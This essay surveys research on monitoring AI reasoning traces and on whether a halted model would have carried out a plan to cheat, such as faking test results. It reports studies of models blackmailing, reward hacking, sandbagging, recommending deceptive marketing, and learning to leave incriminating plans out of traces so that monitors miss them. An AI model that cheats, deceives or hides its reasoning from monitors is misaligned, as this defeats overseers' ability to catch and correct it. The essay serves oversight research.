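The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on where it came from. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting expressions of doubt, ethical concern or other options. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model produced at that point in the trace had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An experimenter who inserts only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that the trace doesn't affect the model's behavior. The result also gives some support to the idea that a halted model might have abandoned its plan, since a doubt of its own can change what it does.

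### Traces that steer the model without stating a plan

A trace can also lead a model to an answer without any sentence that a monitor would flag. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces in which the model gave that answer but never mentioned the hint. They then copied the opening of each trace into a fresh run of the same question without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model reached the wrong answer. Usually, no single sentence was responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, and models given the hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

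The researchers call this *nudged reasoning*. The trace drives the answer but omits what biased the trace. If a wish to finish quickly affected the engineer's model this way, the model could convince itself that her tests were out of date without ever planning to deceive her.

Fu and colleagues give an example of a model acting against what it wrote in its reasoning trace. They asked the model to market a VPN app that secretly collects user data, and told it that downloads, and its promotion, might depend on advertising privacy. In the trace, the model wrote that it must refuse to put downloads ahead of honesty, but it then recommended advertising the app's privacy. Two of their three monitors never flagged the trace in four tries, and the other flagged it once.

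A trace can also accompany a correct answer, and even help a model reach it, without being a sound account of how to get there. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows this in very small models trained on arithmetic word problems for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. Models trained on traces copied from unrelated problems still got 82% of familiar problems right, though none of their own traces was valid. The figures are weak evidence about the engineer's model, which is far larger.

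Yan and Hewitt took whole reasoning traces from models that had learned to cheat and gave them to the original versions of those models, which hadn't. On coding tasks, traces with an explicit plan, such as "We need to produce buggy solution", made the original models cheat more often than traces without one, by 28 percentage points on average. So a written plan can affect what a model does. But the original models may have followed the plan as an instruction, so this result doesn't show that the plan affected the behavior of the model that wrote it.

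The model also sometimes cheated without a stated plan. When it was forbidden to exceed a word limit, traces that only listed many topics to cover led to about as much cheating as traces with a stated plan to write too long an answer.

### Correct readings that count as false alarms

The models in that experiment had learned to cheat because Yan and Hewitt rewarded them for it. Yan and Hewitt trained two copies of each of three models on three tasks, one with a reward that matched the stated task and the other with a flawed reward. In coding, for example, the flawed reward went only to solutions that passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one. On average, the copies trained with the flawed reward cheated in 87% of their runs, and the other copies cheated in 5%.

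The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. Models that exceeded the word limit, sometimes threefold, mostly reasoned about how to stay within it. Some reasoning traces on coding tasks shrank to phrases like "Output code". Training had not penalized these models for their reasoning. They had learned to do what it rewarded while still writing about how to follow the prompt.

To make the cheating visible, Yan and Hewitt had another model work out what earned the flawed reward, then trained new copies to mention this in their traces. The monitor now caught 85% of the cheating on average, but on coding tasks one of the two main scores hardly reflected the improvement. A model could write that it would produce a buggy solution, then make it so buggy that it failed all ten tests. That solution earned no flawed reward, so the run counted as honest, and the monitor was marked wrong for flagging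 it even though it had read the trace correctly.

Suppose the monitor flags all 100 runs of a cheating model and none of an honest one. In 66 runs the cheating model passes some tests and fails others, as the flawed reward requires, and in 34 it fails them all. There are two ways to score the monitor:

- *Did the cheating succeed?* The monitor catches all 66 successes but leaves alone none of the 34 failures. The score multiplies the share of successes caught by √(0 × 1), where 0 and 1 are the shares of negative cases that it leaves alone in the cheating model and the honest one. The result is 0.
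- *Did the model's training reward cheating?* The monitor flags every run of the model whose training did and no run of the other, and scores 1 × 1 = 1.

The actual results came close to these extremes. For one model, the same alarms scored 0.15 by the first standard and 0.97 by the second. Yan and Hewitt call most of the apparent false alarms on the cheating models an artifact of the definition. They did find some real false alarms, mainly when a correctly trained model wrote that it should rate two answers as equal regardless of quality, which sounded suspicious.

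Guan and colleagues ran into the same problem in two tests of sabotage. Their monitors often flagged a model that had tried to carry out a secret harmful task and failed, and they say these cases were "misleadingly labeled as false positives". As a temporary fix, they removed some of the cases. Calling the labels misleading assumes that a failed attempt is worth catching. That assumption is reasonable, and the law of attempt also rests on it, but their data couldn't have established it.

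Every label favors one side in this way. The table below shows how four labels would apply to an alarm raised after a model has written a settled plan to cheat. It assumes that the model's training rewarded cheating.

| What happens next | The cheating succeeded | The model tried to cheat | The model intended to cheat | Training rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cheats and succeeds | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
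| It tries and fails | False alarm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| It drops the plan | False alarm | False alarm | Correct | Correct |
| The monitor stops it before it acts | False alarm | False alarm | Correct | Correct |

The first label is stricter than any of the four views, since even people who think defection requires an act can count an act that fails. The second label fits their view. The third fits the view that a detected intention is already misalignment. The fourth describes the model rather than the run, so under it an alarm would count as correct even on a run in which the model never thought of cheating. It suits someone who wants to know what generally motivates the model, but only if the training worked as expected. The view that a sign before the decision proves no fault has no label of its own. Its defenders would ask whether the model had settled on the plan when the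 alarm went off.

Under the first two labels, a halting monitor that always worked would never raise a correct alarm, because it would halt every model before the model tried to defect. A company that judged its monitor by what happened after each alarm would count the monitor's successes as mistakes.

Labels can also influence how models behave if developers use them in training. In one method, Fu and colleagues gave a model 4 points when its trace committed it to the outcome under study and its answer delivered that outcome. The model lost 2 points if it delivered the outcome without committing to it in the trace, or if it committed to the outcome and then answered differently. This and two other methods generally made traces easier to monitor. But some of the outcomes were deceptive answers, so a model could earn 4 points for planning in its trace to deceive someone and then doing it.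 It would lose points if it stated that plan and then decided against it. This makes a stated plan a better predictor of the act, partly because it discourages the model from abandoning the plan.

### Whether the sign is voluntary

Black can trust Jones's twitch because Jones can't help twitching. A sentence in a reasoning trace could be similarly involuntary, or it could be more like a remark that the model chooses to make.

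Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's *necessity* to reason out loud from its *propensity* to do so. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) quotes them as saying it is unclear how much of the success of trace monitoring depends on each. If a form of cheating is too complex for a model to manage without writing down its reasoning, the monitor will have something to read. But if the model writes down its plans only out of habit, it could leave them out and still cheat.

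Early tests suggested that models had little control over their traces. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI gave 13 models problems with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Letting models think for longer reduced their control further, and telling them they were being monitored increased it only slightly.

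These tests were a proxy for what OpenAI wanted to know. A model that can't keep to lowercase might still leave out one incriminating sentence, particularly if training has rewarded it for that. The models that OpenAI penalized in 2025 stopped writing down their plans without being told to. Training can remove a habit without the model deciding to drop it, so this doesn't show that they chose to hide anything, but it does show that the sign was never as fixed as the twitch.

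OpenAI says that traces are informative because training teaches a reasoning model that its trace is a private space where it won't be punished for "thought crimes". On this explanation, a trace is more like a diary than an involuntary twitch, and a diary can be revealing only while its author believes that nobody will use it against them. A company that halts models because of what they write, and then trains them on the results, weakens the privacy that made the traces informative.

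Models released in 2026 have become better at controlling what their traces show, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A plan in the trace is more like something the model does if the model can edit its trace and knows that a monitor reads it. Such a model comes much closer to meeting Carl Ginet's conditions for being responsible for a sign than one that can't help revealing its plans. Not showing the sign also comes closer to being a robust alternative, because the model would know it had that option. But a model that writes its plan where the engineer can read it is being more open with her than one that conceals it, so she can hold the plan against the model and still give it some credit for not hiding it.

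If the model can control its trace, a trace with nothing wrong in it is also weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat. Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the model can't help revealing its plans and the monitor catches 9 of the 10, only about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining runs involves cheating. If the model withholds most of its plans and the monitor catches 2, about 8 in 1,000 do, which is hardly better than the 10 in 1,000 the engineer would have expected without reading the traces.

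She therefore learns most from a clean trace about acts that the model couldn't perform without writing out its reasoning. The trace might be fair evidence that the model hasn't planned an elaborate way to fake six test results, but it does little to show that the model is telling the truth when it reports that the tests passed.

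## How often would a halted model have defected?

The monitor paused the engineer's model at the sentence about editing the tests, so she can't tell from the model's notes whether it would have made the edit.

The engineer needs to start with older runs that contain a sentence like this one and count how many ended in defection. If she starts with the defections instead, she might find that 9 in 10 began with such a sentence. A monitor that looks for it would then catch most defections, but she still wouldn't know how many models wrote the sentence and then behaved. *Predict or classify* describes the same problem in neuroscience research on decisions to move. Many experiments start from the moment someone presses a button and work backwards through the brain signals. They leave out the times when a person felt an urge to press and held back, which leads to misleading results.

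### Running the model again from the alarm

She can do this with a simulation. She takes the saved run up to the alarm, puts the model in a copy of its environment where an edited test file harms nobody, turns the monitor off and lets the model continue. She does this 100 times. If the model fakes the result in 62 of the reruns, the act followed the sign 62% of the time, and the true rate could reasonably be between about 52% and 71%. Five defections in eight reruns would give almost the same percentage, but the range would be 31% to 86%.

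Shen, Tang and colleagues used this method in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) to study task failure rather than defection. They had an agent try to fix real software bugs, then restarted its failed runs from many points to see where its chance of success dropped sharply. At each restart, the agent had exactly the messages it had received by that point in the original run, and only as many steps as it had left then. Analyzing each failed run took an average of 331 reruns.

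Rebuilding the environment can be harder than rerunning the model. Shen and colleagues replayed the agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the system, compared the output and changed files at every step, and discarded the run if anything differed. They could rebuild 74% of the runs. *MiRL* (2026) describes a similar procedure for restarting coding agents at the point where they misbehaved, to train them not to misbehave. It notes that the same command may give different output depending on the time, chance or the state of the network. A run that used the live internet is therefore hard to rebuild, and an engineer who keeps only the runs she can rebuild may lose some of the most worrying ones.

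She also can't just rerun the task and wait for the sentence to reappear. *MiRL* notes that long runs vary a lot, so reproducing a particular misbehavior could take a great deal of compute.

Reruns can also show whether the flagged sentence marked a turning point. Suppose the model defects in 60 of 100 reruns that start just before the sentence and in 62 of 100 that start just after it. The run was probably already heading for the edit, and the sentence made little difference. If the model defected in only 15 of the reruns that start before the sentence, the sentence would mark an important change.

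It is hard to tell from reading a trace whether a halted model would have defected. Shen and colleagues asked four leading models to mark the step where each failed run first went wrong. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all, and only 7 of 188 answers picked the step where it fell most. The newest models also found mistakes in at least 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. Spotting a coding mistake is different from spotting a plan to cheat, but an engineer who points to the most damning sentence in a trace is making the same kind of guess.

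The model may also notice the simulation. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or playing to what they think a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Reruns could therefore overstate the rate of defection as well as understate it. A rerun from an alarm has an advantage over an invented test because everything up to the alarm really happened. But the simulation has to supply whatever comes next, and an unrealistic detail could reveal the simulation to the model.

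### Where chance enters

One alarm point can lead to different acts because language models generate text by random sampling. The text so far determines the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. A separate piece of software, the *sampler*, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. After "Six tests still fail, so I will", the model might give 50% to "edit", 30% to "report" and 20% to "try". The drawn token is added to the text that the model uses to compute the next probabilities, so one draw can change everything after it.

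A setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling, so the three in the example become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

Developers can also turn sampling off, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, all 100 reruns would then be identical, and the engineer would count either 0 or 100 defections. That count can be misleading if the company normally runs the model with sampling on. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for "edit" and 30% each for "report" and "ask", and the model cheats only if it writes "edit". It would cheat in every rerun without sampling but in only 40% of reruns with sampling,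 which is the figure the engineer needs.

Samplers usually generate their random draws from a starting number called a *seed*. If the company had saved the seed and could rebuild everything else exactly, the engineer could replay the halted run to learn whether this alarm prevented an edit. She wouldn't learn much about what the model tends to do, because the halted run was only one draw among many. To learn that, she has to use a fresh seed for each rerun.

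Chance matters more at some tokens than at others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found *forking tokens*, where sampling a different token leads to a very different outcome. Some were only punctuation marks. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the mix of outcomes, when measured with enough reruns, is fairly steady along most of a text and changes abruptly at a few points. With too few reruns, noise can look like one of these changes. If the monitor fires one token before a fork, the engineer might measure a defection rate of 62% there and something close to 0% or 100% one token later.

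An average over many alarms needs similar care. Suppose she reruns 100 different alarms once each and counts 62 defections. Each run might have had a 62% chance of ending in defection, or 62 might have been certain to end that way and the other 38 certain not to. If the outcomes were certain, the sign covers both settled plans and harmless thoughts, and a better monitor might be able to separate them. If every run had a 62% chance, the outcome depended on draws the sampler hadn't made yet, and no monitor could have done better at that point.

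She can find out which by rerunning each alarm several times. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, chance often made no difference to whether the agent succeeded. When it tried to fix each of 150 bugs eight times, starting from the beginning each time, it fixed 77 every time and never fixed 28.

### How early the outcome shows

A model can lean towards an outcome long before it acts, and Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) measured how early this can be detected. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, they gave reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and used a probe to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The models were fairly small open ones whose extra training in mathematics and science had made them less safe.

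The researchers graded the probe by its F1 score, which combines the share of refusals it found with the share of its predicted refusals that were right. The score rose steadily from about 50 out of 100 at the start of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. In one of their main tests, guessing based on how common refusals were would have scored 27. They estimate that a monitor needs to see about half the reasoning to predict the answer reliably.

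Language models and people who read the traces did worse than the probe. In some traces, the model acknowledged that a request was illegal, but it then complied. Chan and colleagues also trained probes specifically to predict from partial traces, but a probe trained on complete traces did this better. They take this as a sign that later reasoning often elaborates on a stance the model has already reached. But they studied only refusals, and they acknowledge that the activations might merely correlate with the outcome. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) is closer to the engineer's case and reports that probes can often detect reward hacking while the text still looks harmless.

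Some choices can be predicted before the reasoning trace begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. A coding model would also edit a test file by calling a tool. Before the reasoning began, the probes had an AUROC above 90% for both models on both sets of tasks. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and was close to 100% by the end. The earliest prediction matched the last one a little over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model's choice may have changed during the trace, or the first prediction may have been wrong.

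They also steered the models along the direction that separated the two choices. At the strongest setting, this changed the choice in up to 79% of cases, while steering along an unrelated direction changed none. In one example, a user asked for a children's song, but the model's only tool adjusted the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. So the early lean probably helps to cause the choice, and the model may then produce reasons for it in the trace. But the lean is only an inclination if the model can still overcome it, as the later changes suggest.

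In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model settles on an answer. They cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and measured its confidence. Usually a single sentence caused most of the change in confidence, after which the answer stayed the same. This *commitment boundary* came 13–23% of the way through the trace in one model and 43–68% in another.

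Before the boundary, models were often quite confident in an answer that they later dropped. After it, they still expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but this had little effect. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the text up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary.

The boundary is the closest measurement so far of t2, the moment of decision, although the experiment used mathematics, logic and science problems where reasoning had made the model more confident. If plans to cheat develop in the same way, a monitor that fires before the boundary could halt a model that was confident in its plan but about to drop it. A doubt the model writes after the boundary would then be weak evidence that it would have turned back.

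How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settled on their answers to easy factual questions from the start. In 215 of 522 traces on such questions, the probe's confidence in the model's final answer was at least 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. The engineer's model might likewise settle on a simple lie much sooner than on an elaborate one.

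Experiments that force an early answer can't show what a halted model would have done if it had continued. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model would answer correctly if stopped now from the chance that its eventual answer will be correct. The same distinction applies to cheating. A model forced to hand in its work just after thinking of the edit might fake the result, even if it would have reported honestly after another minute's thought. The engineer's reruns therefore have to let the model finish thinking.

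The paper also points out that an exact forecast of the final outcome can't predict its own next revision. Applied to the engineer's model, this means that if the chance of defection is 62% at the alarm, the average chance one paragraph later is also 62%. But the runs will have spread out. Of 100 reruns, 60 might now have a 90% chance of ending in defection and 40 a 20% chance, which still averages 62%:

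0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%.

If the company halted the model later, its average estimate of the chance of defection would stay the same, but it could better tell the dangerous runs from the harmless ones.

### People who cancel at the last moment

People's voluntary movements also have an early sign, a slow build-up of brain activity called the *readiness potential* that usually comes before them. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can still cancel a movement once this signal has begun.

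*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment. After a green light came on, participants waited about two seconds and could then press a button with their foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light signaled them to stop. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used brain recordings from this phase to train a classifier to predict the presses, which it did imperfectly. The classifier then turned on the red light whenever it predicted that a participant was about to move.

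People could cancel only if the red light appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. *Probing for Intentions* describes a different method that puts the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds. By either estimate, the readiness potential doesn't guarantee the movement.

The readiness potential may still be necessary for movement. *Suppress Me if You Can* reports an experiment in which participants saw the size of their readiness potential after each movement and tried to find a way of moving that kept it small. The researchers found no evidence that anyone could. Such a signal would be useful to Black because Jones couldn't hide it, but Black would sometimes step in when Jones was about to stop himself.

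The experiment is weaker evidence about halted models than it first appears, because the red light was a signal to stop. It shows that people could cancel when prompted, but not how often they would have cancelled unprompted. A monitor that halts the model gives it no chance to cancel. To copy the experiment, a company would have to warn the model and see whether it dropped its plan.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which also discusses the experiment, warns that the point of no return varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to identify in a single case. It therefore advises against having a machine carry out a critical action as soon as it detects the signal, since the person would lose the chance to reconsider. The engineer would make a similar mistake if she recorded an edit as practically certain because her monitor had detected the sign.

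Software can stop a model's edit just before it changes the file, so a company can wait longer to intervene than the experimenters could. OpenAI's October 2026 monitoring checks the model at several points between a sign of intent to defect and the act itself. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. An alert may therefore concern a plan or an action the model has already begun, and a rerun has to start from that plan or action.

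### When real plans are rare

The engineer's alarm came from one monitor among a great many runs, and how much it shows depends on how rare real plans are. Suppose that a company monitors a million runs, of which 100 contain a real plan to defect. These figures are invented, as are the rest in this example. The monitor catches 95% of the plans and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs:

- 95% of 100 is 95 true alarms.
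- 1% of 999,900 is 9,999 false alarms.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or 0.94%, involve a plan. In general, if b is the share of runs with a plan, s the share of plans that the monitor catches and f the share of other runs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that involve a plan = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

The monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmless runs, but there are 9,999 harmless runs for every one with a plan, so its false alarms greatly outnumber the plans it catches. An alarm still raises the chance that a run contains a plan from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. But it would be unreasonable to call a model misaligned on those odds alone.

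Now suppose that models would carry out 60% of their plans if nobody stopped them, that this rate is the same for plans the monitor catches and plans it misses, and that runs without a plan never end in defection. The monitor then prevents 57 defections, and 3 of the 5 plans it misses end in defection. About 1 alarm in 177 stops a model that would have defected.

A model can defect without showing the sign, as the misses demonstrate, and the false alarms show how far the sign is from guaranteeing defection. The company can reduce the false alarms by halting a run only when a second monitor agrees. Suppose the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it.

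| | One monitor | Two monitors that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 10,094 | about 190 |
| Alarms that involve a plan | 95 (under 1%) | about 90 (47%) |
| Defections prevented | 57 | about 54 |
| Defections that get through | 3 | about 6 |

Nearly half the alarms now involve a real plan, though about three more defections occur. The improvement would be much smaller if both monitors tended to make the same mistakes, for example because the same harmless phrases set them off.

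The company would have to get the 60% figure from reruns. Rerunning all 10,094 alarms 100 times each would take about a million reruns, as many as the original number of runs. A random sample of 200 alarms would take far fewer, but would contain only about two real plans. It makes more sense to rerun the 190 or so alarms on which both monitors agree, which would take about 19,000 reruns.

The result would apply only to plans that both monitors can recognize. Models might carry out plans they don't spell out at a higher or lower rate. To learn about those plans, the company would also have to examine quiet runs, where no alarm indicates which ones to check. With five missed plans among almost 990,000 quiet runs, a random check of 5% of the runs would have less than a one in four chance of including any of the five.
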